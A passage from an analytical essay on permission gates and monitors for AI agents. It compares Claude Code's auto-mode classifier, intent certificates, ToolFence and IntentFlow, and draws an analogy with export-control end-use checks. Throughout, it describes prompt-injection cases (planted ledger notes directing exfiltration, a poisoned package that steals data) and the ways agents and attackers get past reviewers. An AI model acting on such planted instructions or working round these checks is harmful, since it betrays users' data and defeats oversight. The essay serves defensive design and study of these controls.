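The 1,053-tester study is good evidence that people make poor reviewers of a long stream of mostly safe commands, but much weaker evidence about whether a reviewer should ignore the agent's reason. Anthropic didn't vary the reason that accompanied the command, and the testers differed from the classifier in many ways besides what they had read. To isolate the effect of the reason, an experiment would have to show similar reviewers the same command with a true reason, a false reason, or no reason.

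The study also compared the two using only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false-alarm rate comes from Anthropic's earlier test on its own employees' calls. Anthropic sells Claude Code and designed both tests, which is another reason to want the result repeated elsewhere.

Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

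Trajectory Labs, an outside firm that Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, whose reviewer does read the agent's justification, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. These results can't show which reviewer is better designed, because the models themselves differed widely. Without a reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

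### Cloudflare's case for limits outside the text

Auto mode keeps the agent's words from the classifier, but the classifier still has to infer from text what the user wants. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal published by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that such inferences should never set the limits of what an agent can do. An estimate of intent can help in judging risk, but an attacker can change the estimate by planting text where the agent will read it.

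Under this model, the company fixes the agent's permissions before the task begins, using a template for that kind of task. The agent can ask for less than the template allows, but nothing it writes can get it more. The harness checks every call against these permissions. A separate network control blocks connections to any destination the permissions don't cover, in case the agent gets around the harness.

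The permissions can also shrink during the task, which Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. In its example, an agent reconciles a company's accounts every night. For ten minutes, the agent may fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary to the finance team's channel. Because the report contains protected data, the harness removes the agent's access to the processor and the support desk before passing it the report.

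One of the ledgers contains a planted note with an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case "for audit". The agent tries, and the harness refuses because the agent no longer has that permission. The network control would block a direct connection to the same address. The agent also could not hide the data in its summary, which has room only for a status and numerical totals. None of these controls depends on whether the agent believed the note, and no explanation from the agent could change the result.

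Silverlock applies the same principle to records. The log of what the agent did comes from the harness, the network and the other control points, because planted text that changes an agent's actions can also change its account of them. The model's own reports may supplement that log but can't replace it.

Anthropic's documentation makes a similar distinction. If a user tells Claude Code not to push any code, the classifier will block pushes. But the classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the block can lapse if the harness drops the message containing the instruction when it shortens a long conversation. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that the harness enforces before the classifier runs.

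Fixed limits have their own weaknesses. Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will stop harmless work as well as attacks, and that data can still leak through a destination the company has approved. Fixed limits also do little to prevent misuse of the access they allow. If the template for invoice matching included the ledger export, the finance agent could take every customer's details without breaking any limit.

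### When the same command can be right or wrong

Judging only the action is difficult when a good and a bad purpose lead to the same command, as with the coding agent that commented out line 22 of a test file. A reviewer that ignores the agent's reason may lose the only information that distinguishes the two purposes.

Anthropic answers that the user's request supplies the context. An agent is right to cancel a computing job if the user asked for it, but not if the job belongs to somebody else, whatever the agent says. This works well when the request is specific, but at launch Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous.

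In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such cases with 128 requests, many of which left something open, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". They placed other people's similarly named jobs nearby. The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the request covered. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). Of those 115, 51 were file edits, which never reached the classifier. For example, when the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it could delete the job's entry from a file in the working folder. The classifier allowed 64 (70.3%) of the 91 unauthorised changes it did judge, and it blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

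Ji and colleagues chose these cases to be hard, and they caution against comparing their results with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has also added rules and changed the classifier's model since they ran their tests. Even so, a vague request doesn't always supply enough context, and the agent's reason wouldn't reliably supply the rest, because an agent that has picked the wrong job will probably believe and say that it belongs to the user. The reviewer needs to know who owns the job, and the harness can look that up.

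Anthropic has moved toward this approach. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, the harness now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether code is going to a public or a private destination, since an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one. The harness collects these facts itself, so the agent can't improve its chances of approval by rewording them.

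*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with Caper, a system that runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace before an AI reviewer decides on it. The reviewer gets a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state.

The test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool containing destructive code. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. When the reviewer had only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When it also had the report of effects, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A reviewer given only the command and the report did best, blocking no harmless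 twins and allowing harm in 1.0% of the dangerous tasks.

Auto mode performed poorly on these tasks, with harm in 62.7% of the dangerous ones, because neither the command nor the request showed what the tool would do. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, had described a similar attack, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch some files with a program that secretly steals data. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would stop it. The agent's declared purpose wouldn't help, because an honest agent that didn't know about the hidden code would give the same innocent reason in both cases.

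In Wu and colleagues' tasks, the harm appears only when the tool is run, which favours a system that observes effects. A trial run is possible only if the harness can contain and undo the result, which rules out actually sending an email. A malicious program could also detect the trial and behave well until it ended.

A trial run of the agent that commented out line 22 would show the same change to the same file under either purpose. Someone who ignores reasons has to treat an agent the same way whichever purpose it has. Claude Code's default rules do this for tests that guard security, which an agent may not disable for any purpose the user hasn't approved. Where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, a company can allow the change and inspect the finished work.

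Ignoring reasons is hardest on an honest agent with a need that nobody foresaw. If the tool for looking up single invoices had broken, exporting the ledger might be the finance agent's only way to finish the job, and a reviewer that never reads reasons couldn't take that into account. The agent would have to explain the problem to the accountant and ask for explicit permission. The accountant would then hear the agent's reason, and people can be persuaded too. In a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, professional analysts followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time.

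## The case for taking the purpose from the person who set the task

An agent with an unforeseen need has to go back to the accountant who set the task. Zhu and Wang want the system to fix the purpose from the user's request in every case, before the agent reads anything else.

The main advantage of using the person's request is that it comes first. The accountant asked for a check of November's invoices before the agent opened any of them, so an instruction planted in an invoice can't have influenced the request. The agent writes its declared purpose later, when it may already have read an attacker's text. Claude Code's classifier also relies on the user's messages, but it interprets them again at every check. Zhu and Wang instead turn the request into a list of limits at the start and check every later call against that list.

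### The intent certificate

Zhu and Wang place a gateway between the agent and the company's data. It works in five steps:

1. The gateway turns the request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request covers. Fixed rules or an AI model can draft the certificate, but only from the user's own authenticated message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's earlier replies can't add to it.
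2. The gateway removes every tool that the certificate doesn't cover from the list the agent can choose from.
3. When the agent calls one of the remaining tools, the gateway compares the details of the call with the certificate, including which records it would touch and how many.
4. If the call fits, the gateway runs it, asks the user to confirm it, works out its effects in advance or saves it as a draft for review. If it doesn't fit, the gateway refuses it or asks the user to clarify the request. Only low-risk calls under a high-confidence certificate run immediately.
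5. The certificate expires, for example after a set time or once the action is complete.

The finance agent's certificate might allow it to read and compare records, limit it to November's invoices and the payments against them, and forbid exports and changes. The ledger export would disappear from its list of tools. If a planted note gave the agent the tool's name and the agent called it, the gateway would block the call. The third step would also catch a request for every invoice since 2020, which uses a permitted tool but goes beyond November. None of these decisions depends on the agent's declared purpose.

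A request can only narrow an agent's access, because the gateway offers only the tools that both the company's standing rules and the certificate allow. Each call must also satisfy both. A mistaken certificate can therefore hide a tool the agent needs, but it can't unlock one that the company forbids.

The certificate can, however, fail to narrow the agent's access enough. If it wrongly covered exports and the company's rules allowed them, the ledger export would be back on the list, and only a review could stop it. Zhu and Wang therefore separate two guarantees. The agent can never exceed the standing rules, provided every call goes through the gateway. It stays within the user's request only if the certificate also reflects that request accurately and the gateway correctly predicts what each call will do.

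Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records, show them and delete whichever one the user approves, the first certificate covers only finding and showing them. The gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion after the user approves a record.

Zhu and Wang tested the system with three openly available models on 34 invented tasks, running each task three times per model. Of the 306 runs, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request, and none of these ended in an unsafe action. But the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts, which a tired reviewer might later approve. In 24 of them, the agent asked for more than the user had requested, such as a larger amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it.

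The absence of unsafe actions is weak evidence that the certificates work, because the underlying system already saved risky changes as drafts and Zhu and Wang didn't run the models without certificates for comparison. In a separate scripted test of 176 tasks, the underlying system prevented every unsafe action without certificates, but only by saving all 132 proposed actions as drafts, including those from attacks. With certificates the researchers wrote by hand, the number of drafts fell to 44, and none went beyond the user's request. The gateway also hid about three-quarters of the tools on average, including every high-risk tool that the request didn't justify.

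Models were much worse at writing certificates. In another test, they identified the kind of action a user wanted in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. A model can easily tell that the accountant wants to compare invoices with payments, but has more trouble recognizing that the payments for November's invoices may have arrived in December. A certificate that missed this would block records the agent needs.

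### Matching tools to the conversation

In *Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI*, Cisco researchers El Helou, Ryder and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler system that checks only whether a tool suits the task. One AI model reads the conversation and writes a short description of the user's task. A second model compares this description with the name and description of the tool the agent wants, then approves or refuses the tool.

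They tested four models in both roles. On 935 pairs, each made up of one written task and one tool, the models wrongly allowed 2% to 8% of the unsuitable tools and wrongly blocked at most 2% of the suitable ones. A harder set used conversations between two AI agents, one playing the user and the other the assistant. In half of the design, the assistant had secret orders to use an unrelated tool while appearing to help. When these conversations ran to several turns, the models wrongly allowed 10% to 20% of the unsuitable tools and wrongly blocked 1% to 7% of the suitable ones.

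El Helou and colleagues attribute the higher error rates to the difficulty of working out a user's aim from a long conversation. Another likely cause is that the first model also reads the assistant's replies and any earlier tool results. An assistant with secret orders can ask leading questions to influence how the user's task is described. The purpose is then no longer entirely the user's, and the system loses the advantage of settling it early.

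The second model also never sees the details of the call. It could refuse the finance agent's ledger export as unsuitable for matching invoices. But if it approved the tool for looking up invoices, it could not tell whether the agent was looking up the wrong ones.

### Checking recipients and amounts

An attacker can sometimes use the same tool the user asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay, and a planted instruction changes the recipient to Mallory. The tool and the amount still match the user's request. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this by attaching limits to the individual values in a call.

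Before the task starts, an AI model is given only the user's request and a vetted list of tools, and it writes a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, its kind of effect and how many times the agent may use it. It also specifies whether each sensitive value must match the request exactly or come from a particular source, such as a bill the user told the agent to read. The agent chooses the values that carry no authority.

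A program with no AI model in it then checks every call. It uses a Petri net, a mathematical model in which an action can happen only while the right tokens are available. The request to pay BillPay creates one token, marked with that recipient and amount. A payment to Mallory doesn't match the token, and a second payment to BillPay fails because the first used up the token. Nothing the agent reads, such as a document naming Mallory, can create a token.

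Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four sets of attacks. These are the results for one of the models, Qwen3-max:

| Test set | Kind of attack | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, ToolFence | Honest tasks completed, no defence | Honest tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions planted in material the agent reads | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
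| ASB | Planted instructions and false memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Misleading tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The checks on individual values provided most of the protection. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test with another model, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions across several records so that a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the task.

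*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) examines a mistake that can happen without an attacker. A user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, so a check on where the address came from would accept the address. The paper's system, IntentFlow, also checks whether the user meant that address. It writes a contract listing the recipients, files, databases and other targets that the request covers, and uses a directory to translate phrases such as "my manager" into addresses.

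In 50 tests where the wrong value came from a trusted source, checking only the source stopped none of the calls. IntentFlow stopped all 50 and allowed all 50 matching legitimate tasks. A stricter rule requiring every value to appear word for word in the request also stopped all 50 bad calls, but it refused 16 of the legitimate tasks because people often describe things instead of giving their exact values.

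On a broader set of 200 attacks, 101 succeeded when the system checked only sources, and 24 succeeded against IntentFlow. All 24 altered content, such as the subject of an email or the text of a file, and none changed a recipient or a destination. If the accountant asked the finance agent to email the unmatched invoices to a manager, IntentFlow could make sure the email went to the manager, but not that the list was correct.

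These results come from favourable conditions. Ameur and colleagues gave IntentFlow correct contracts and, in the broader test, told it which documents contained planted text. When an AI model wrote the broader test's contracts instead, none of the 400 decisions changed, but the researchers caution that this mostly shows how easy the requests were to interpret. Zhu and Wang's models often got the exact records wrong, so a company shouldn't assume that its own contracts would be as accurate.

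### The cost to honest work

A system that takes its limits from the request will block honest work whenever the request leaves out something the agent needs. None of Zhu and Wang's 108 honest runs finished without further review. In 36, the gateway saved a draft for someone to approve. Most of the rest failed because the model's tool calls were malformed, which is partly the models' fault. But when the researchers applied stricter limits to the recorded runs, unsafe drafts fell from 40 to 0 and honest drafts fell from 36 to 15.

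IntentFlow blocked none of the 200 ordinary honest tasks in its main test. But only 14 of 30 honest tasks (46.7%) succeeded in a separate test on endpoints, the addresses of the databases and services that an agent contacts. This was because IntentFlow often couldn't match the endpoint to the user's request. With so few tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. The finance agent could run into the same problem, since the accountant asked about "payments received" without naming the database that holds them.

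Allowing endpoints that IntentFlow couldn't identify didn't help any more honest tasks succeed, and it let 5 of 30 attacks through. Asking the user about uncertain cases instead raised the success rate for honest tasks to 93.3% (28 of 30), and no attacks succeeded.

The 93.3% result assumes a user who always answers correctly, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. IntentFlow would also have to ask the user about roughly half of the honest tasks in this test.

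ToolFence instead sends requests for missing permissions to a separate AI reviewer. Without that reviewer, the share of tasks that one model completed while under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. The original request evidently didn't contain enough information to finish many of the tasks. The reviewer can grant the missing permissions, but it has to judge a proposal from the agent, and Li and colleagues found that attackers could sometimes lead it to grant permissions that were too broad.

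The harm from a refusal also depends on when it comes. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then starts the rental application. The letting agency's own agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the flat and the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the system to explain the choice to the user before it stops the process. They also want each permission to include instructions for undoing any steps that can be reversed, such as cancelling a pending charge.

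The finance agent's task carries less of this risk because a refused lookup leaves nothing half-finished. A company could reasonably accept more wrongful refusals there than in a task that spends money partway through.

Companies had been slow to adopt this approach. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found none that used the request as a fixed standard for judging later actions. At least 14 products used each of the main alternatives: written rules, approval prompts and limits on what the agent could reach. The count is zero only under a strict definition, because Claude Code's auto mode, launched a month earlier, already compared calls with the user's messages.

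### Signed limits on a purchase

In online shopping, the user can sign the limits. Mastercard and Google introduced a standard for this, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase. Shops and banks can use the record to settle disputes.

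Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* specification, still a draft, defines a chain of signed records. The card issuer signs the first, which links the cardholder to a key on their device. The cardholder signs the second with that key. If the cardholder is present, the second record covers the purchase they have just approved. If the agent will shop alone, the second record limits what the agent may buy and identifies the agent's key, which the agent then uses to sign the purchase. By contrast, the party asking for the goods signs an end-use certificate.

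Suppose a user signs an instruction to spend no more than $150 at a particular shop on running shoes suitable for wet trails. A valid signature shows that somebody with the user's key approved those terms and that nobody has altered them since. The shop and the bank can check that the purchase meets the limits on price and seller. They can't tell from the signature whether the shoes suit wet trails, or whether the user read the terms before signing.

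The signed limits also leave out the circumstances of the purchase, such as whether the account has enough money in it. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, the limits describe what the agent is buying, for whom, at what price and with which card. The draft proposes additional limits to cover the circumstances.

Fourez presents the standard as a response to the question of how anyone can know that an agent is doing exactly what the user asked. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, says only that it provides evidence of what the user approved, and the signatures support this narrower claim.

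### Whether anyone can verify an intention

Bhatia and Neuman object to the word "verified" in this context. They distinguish between whether an action follows the rules and whether it does what the user wanted. A system can predict that a purchase will stay under $150 and afterwards confirm that it did. It can't directly confirm whether the purchase matched the user's intention, because the intention is in the user's mind. The user's reaction is imperfect evidence of that intention, since people who like the outcome may approve of an action they never meant to authorise.

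They consider the cryptography in Verifiable Intent sound and acknowledge that the standard doesn't claim to enforce a user's open-ended instructions, but they worry that its name will lead regulators and users to think it does. They would have systems report whether an action passes the rules separately from an estimate, marked as uncertain, of how well the action fits the user's intention. They would require a higher estimate before a system takes an action that is harder to undo.

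Without a reliable record of what users intended, a company can't easily tell whether an estimate of 80% is right 80% of the time. The estimate also loses its meaning when one company's agent passes it to another's, because the conversation behind it stays with the first company. The second company would have to trust the number or ask for private messages. Signed limits on price or recipient avoid this problem because anyone who receives them can check them.

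Zhu and Wang reply that a gateway doesn't need access to the user's mind. They describe the certificate as a limited record of one request, and explicitly not as proof of what the user privately wanted. The gateway only has to determine whether a call falls within that record. If the accountant's certificate covers reading November's invoices, the gateway can refuse a ledger export without knowing what the accountant was thinking.

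This is a good answer for enforcement. Limits on tools, recipients, amounts and dates are definite enough for a program to check, and they stop many harmful calls whatever the agent believes or declares. Bhatia and Neuman also make intentions sound harder to know than they usually are. Most people would agree that a request to check November's invoices doesn't cover exporting every customer's bank details. El Helou and colleagues asked five people to judge each unclear pair of task and tool, and kept only the pairs on which all five agreed. That gave them a usable standard for many requests, but it also removed the disputed cases, where a gate is most likely to go wrong.

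The reply is less convincing about how the record is created. A person or program has to turn the request into limits, and the 24 drafts with missing or weak limits show that a definite check can enforce the wrong ones. The request can also be a poor guide. Wang and colleagues point out that "fix this bug" leaves most of the limits unspecified, while "read the file and follow its instructions" hands control to whoever wrote the file.

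An attacker's details can even appear in the user's own request. In one ToolFence test, the system wrongly allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised calls. All 5 came from a single task in which the user's message gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the payment matched the request exactly. Catching it would have required checking who owned the account, which neither the user's words nor the agent's stated reason could establish.

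## The export-control approach of signed end use, vetted buyers and later inspection

To catch the payment to the false landlord, somebody would have had to investigate the recipient. Export-control officials routinely investigate buyers. Besides asking for an end-use certificate, they examine the buyer's history and sometimes visit its premises.

Export officials don't treat a signed end-user certificate as proof of how the goods will be used. *Who's Buying?*, a 2008 study by the Geneva research group Small Arms Survey, reports that an arms trafficker could buy a blank certificate, already signed and stamped, from a corrupt official for as little as $200. The study concludes that certificates work only within a wider system, in which officials weigh the risk of diversion, verify the documents and follow up after shipment.

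### What the signature adds

A certificate ties a named party to a specific promise. Suppose a factory abroad buys a machine tool to make pump parts, and the tool later turns up in a missile workshop. The exporting government can go back to the signer, who can't claim there were no conditions. The certificate also gives an inspector specific claims to check, such as where the tool is and what it is making.

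Officials also value the signature because it exposes the signer to fines or jail under export laws, but these penalties are often hard to impose because the buyer is usually in another country. The CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), a confidential study by American officials, found that investigators could seldom get evidence in the form that a criminal conviction required, whether the suspect was American or foreign. The Commerce Department relied increasingly on published orders suspending violators from trade in American exports. It had brought roughly 200 such cases since the start of the Cold War, a third of them against foreigners.

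Half a century later, Small Arms Survey described most buyers' promises as a "declaration of honour". Unless the sales contract included the promise, the exporting country often had no legal remedy when a buyer broke it, and its main sanction was to refuse later licences for the same buyer or country. That threat gives a buyer who wants to continue importing a reason to keep its promise, but it is a much weaker deterrent for one who needs only a single shipment.

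### From the Cold War embargo to national licensing

The present system grew out of the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that the NATO countries relied on better technology instead of trying to match the Warsaw Pact's numbers of troops and conventional weapons, so they had to keep that technology out of Soviet hands. From 1949, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated their restrictions.

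Each CoCom member licensed its own exports but had little power over a buyer in another member's territory, so in early 1951 CoCom adopted a pair of documents. In the first, an import certificate, the buyer promised its own government, which did have power over it, not to divert or re-export the goods without permission. The exporting country's authorities received this certificate with the licence application. When the goods arrived, the importing country issued the second document, a delivery verification, certifying that the goods had come under its export controls.

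Traders forged certificates until governments began sending copies directly to each other. The CFEP Drafting Group credited this change, along with other improvements, with largely ending the problem. Goods could also be diverted in transit. From January 1955, CoCom members agreed to stop one another's embargoed goods from passing through their territory to the Soviet bloc, unless a further certificate showed that the country of origin had intended them to go there.

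Members also reduced paperwork for traders they trusted. COCOM's *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* (1959) describes import certificates that covered unlimited quantities of goods for six months. American officials recorded every transaction under each certificate on its own accounting sheet. A COCOM subcommittee wanted wider use of such certificates for regular trade, provided that the exporters and importers had "the entire confidence of their authorities".

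CoCom stopped operating on 31 March 1994, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser agreement among exporting countries, later succeeded it. National governments continued to handle licensing. In July 2026, the official online edition of the American rules, eCFR's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, still listed the old procedure for import certificates and delivery verification, along with a separate end-user statement for China.

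### One machine tool, from certificate to inspection

Suppose the factory that makes pump parts wants to buy its machine tool from an American manufacturer, and the sale needs a licence. American rules provide for a statement from both the purchaser and the final recipient, which may be different companies. A typical certificate describes the goods, their quantity and value, the supplier, the end user and the intended use.

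The buyer's signed promise usually also limits what the buyer may do with the goods later. Small Arms Survey found that these limits vary widely in strength. Some ban re-export, and others require the exporting country's permission. Weaker ones allow re-export to certain countries, or with permission from the buyer's own government, and the weakest require only that the buyer notify the exporting country.

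In the small-arms trade, a government buying weapons usually signs the certificate itself. A private importer signs an end-use statement, and its government adds an import certificate confirming that it knows about the sale and doesn't object. Any promise about re-export then binds only the importer.

A statement can also secure the buyer's consent to inspection. According to FreightWaves' *Fifty people added to BIS Unverified List*, a buyer that officials have been unable to verify must give a physical address and declare the end use when it deals with an American exporter. It must also agree to cooperate with government checks and to provide documents about the shipment on request.

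Next, officials need to check that the certificate is genuine, though this shows only who made the promise. Several countries, including Italy and China, give this job to their embassies. Asking the government named on the certificate will expose a forgery. It will also expose a genuine form sold by an official, unless the official has also been paid to confirm it, a service that Small Arms Survey describes as much rarer and more expensive.

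The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant a license, in consultation with other departments, including Defense. *Export Controls* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how officials check the parties against several lists of known or suspected violators. Some lists prohibit dealings, while others serve as a warning. The Unverified List names buyers the Bureau has been unable to check, and the Bureau calls a party's presence on it a "Red Flag".

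The order itself can also be a warning sign. Small Arms Survey gives the example of a country ordering weapons that its armed forces aren't known to use. The same doubt would arise if the factory ordered a tool far more precise than any pump requires. Officials also consider the brokers and shippers involved, and whether the buyer can keep the goods secure, since even an honest buyer can lose them to thieves or corrupt staff.

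If doubts remain, an official may visit the factory for a pre-licence check. The official can confirm that the business exists, does the work it claims and has a plausible use for the tool, but not what it will do with the tool in two years. The company's managers may also know about the visit in advance. Under the process described by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, a specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the inspecting officer arranges the visit with them and the American embassy.

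Once the bureau approves the licence, the manufacturer ships the tool. Customs officers can inspect it before it leaves, and the importing country can certify its arrival. In 2008, Belgium required proof of delivery within three months and Italy within 180 days. These checks can reveal that the tool disappeared on the way, but they offer no protection once it has reached the factory.

A post-shipment verification covers that later period by sending an officer to collect evidence at the factory. Small Arms Survey found that the ten leading small-arms exporters largely neglected such monitoring. Britain, for example, focused on assessing risk before granting a licence and monitored exports only where it thought a visit would be useful.

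American inspectors also visit buyers whose goods needed no licence, and GAO found that such exports accounted for more than half of the Commerce Department's checks from 2008 to 2010. A company could similarly have an auditor examine some of its agents' calls that ran without review.

### Favourable, unfavourable or unverified

After either kind of visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. A specialist records the result within five days, and a supervisor decides the final rating. The Inspector General sets out what each one means and what should follow:

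- **Favourable:** The buyer is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations. Nobody needs to do anything more.
- **Unfavourable:** There are signs of unauthorised use, diversion or another violation. The specialist adds the parties to an internal watch list and creates a lead for investigators.
- **Unverified:** The officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate, the business was impossible to find or nobody could say what had happened to the item. The specialist adds the parties to the watch list and nominates them for the public Unverified List.

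Under the unverified rating, a failed inspection counts as neither a clean result nor a finding of guilt. According to FinIntegrity, companies can still trade with a party on the Unverified List if they take extra steps, and the listing isn't meant as a punishment. But if a foreign government keeps inspectors out, the United States moves its companies to the more restrictive Entity List after 60 days. Without that rule, a government could shield its companies indefinitely by refusing visits.

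An auditor could rate the finance agent's ledger export in the same way. The rating is favourable if the records show that the agent matched November's invoices and deleted the file, and unfavourable if they show that it used the file for a sales mailing. If the agent passed the file to an outside service that keeps no accessible log, the auditor can't tell what happened and should rate the export unverified. A harness that reports only contradictions, as EPISTEME does, would report nothing in that last case, and a reader could easily mistake the lack of a report for a good result.

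A favourable rating records only what the officer found on the day of the inspection, and the factory could sell the tool a week later.

### Buyers vetted once

Checking every shipment is slow when the same reputable company repeatedly buys the same goods. In 2007, the United States created validated end-user status for such buyers. Suppliers can send approved goods to a company with this status without applying for a licence each time.

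The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* lists what officials consider before granting a company VEU status: its record of using goods only for appropriate purposes, its compliance with American export rules, its ability to guard against diversion, its ties to other companies and its government's own export controls. The company must acknowledge in writing that diversion is prohibited, and agree to keep records and let American officials inspect its sites.

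A committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, along with other agencies where appropriate, then has 30 days to decide on a complete application. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must vote unanimously to grant the status, so one department's objection can keep a company out, at least until another agency appeals. Removing the status takes only a majority vote.

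The status also covers only named goods at named sites, and approval in one country doesn't carry over to another. Goods sent to China under the general version of the scheme may be used only for civil purposes. Everything the company stated in its application counts as a continuing representation, so it must promptly report any significant change. By contrast, an AI agent's statement of purpose ordinarily describes only the moment when it requests a capability, and nothing obliges the agent to correct it later.

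In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended the scheme to data centres. Data centres are harder to inspect because an operator can keep every chip where it promised and still rent the computing power to someone the exporting government would have refused. The rules therefore required operators to report twice a year on the chips they held, how they were using the computing power, and who their customers were.

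A newer rule applies to changes of use more widely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that starts doing this after delivery needs a licence then, although there is an exception for commercial recommendation systems such as those of online shops. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original sale.

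The finance agent could work under a similar rule. If it exported the ledger to reconcile invoices, it would need new permission to use the file for a sales mailing, and so would any sub-agent that received a copy.

The government can withdraw validated status without accusing anyone of diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the Chinese chip businesses of Samsung, SK hynix and Intel from the list of validated end users with effect from 31 December 2025. The notice gave no reason beyond a committee's decision. Suppliers can still apply for individual licences, and the bureau expected about 1,000 extra applications a year. A company could likewise withdraw a trusted agent's standing permission and have a reviewer check each call again.

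### The same steps at an agent's gate

Most of the export process has some equivalent for an agent, though the match is closer at some steps than at others.

| Export control | Agent gate | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer signs an end-use certificate | Agent writes its declared purpose | No counterpart to a signatory who can be fined or jailed |
| Buyer's government confirms the certificate | Harness identifies the agent and its user | No counterpart to an outside authority vouching for the promise |
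| Officials review the application and check lists | Reviewer compares the call with the task and the rules | Close |
| Official visits the buyer before approval | Operator tests the agent, or the harness looks up relevant facts | Partial, since an agent may behave differently in a test |
| Importing country verifies delivery | Harness runs the call and logs the result | Close, and much faster |
| Inspector visits after delivery | Auditor compares the effect record with the declared purpose | Partial, since the record can miss what happens elsewhere |
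| Officials suspend or prosecute a violator | Operator withdraws the tool or shuts the agent down | Partial, since only people and companies can be prosecuted |
| Validated buyer needs no licence for each shipment | Trusted agent or user has standing permission | Partial, since a new model may replace the one the operator tested |
| New use requires a new licence | New use of the data requires a new request | Partial, since the harness has to notice the change |

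The lack of a signatory who can be punished matters most. An agent has no assets for a court to seize and can't go to prison, so its statement of purpose resembles an end-use certificate but lacks the legal risk that gives a buyer's signature some of its value.

The accountant could sign instead and take responsibility for the ledger export, or the company could accept liability for whatever its agent does. That would restore a responsible party but change what the signature means. The factory's director decides what the factory does with its machine tool, and can keep the promise by giving orders. The accountant doesn't choose the agent's individual steps and may not understand them, so the accountant's signature would be closer to a guarantee of somebody else's conduct.

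AI agents are easier to inspect than exported goods. An export officer has to travel to a factory, often by appointment, and sees it for a few hours, while a harness can record every call as it happens without warning the agent. A company borrowing from export control could reasonably rely less on the signed promise and more on later inspection within the systems the harness can observe.

### Vetted users of AI hacking tools

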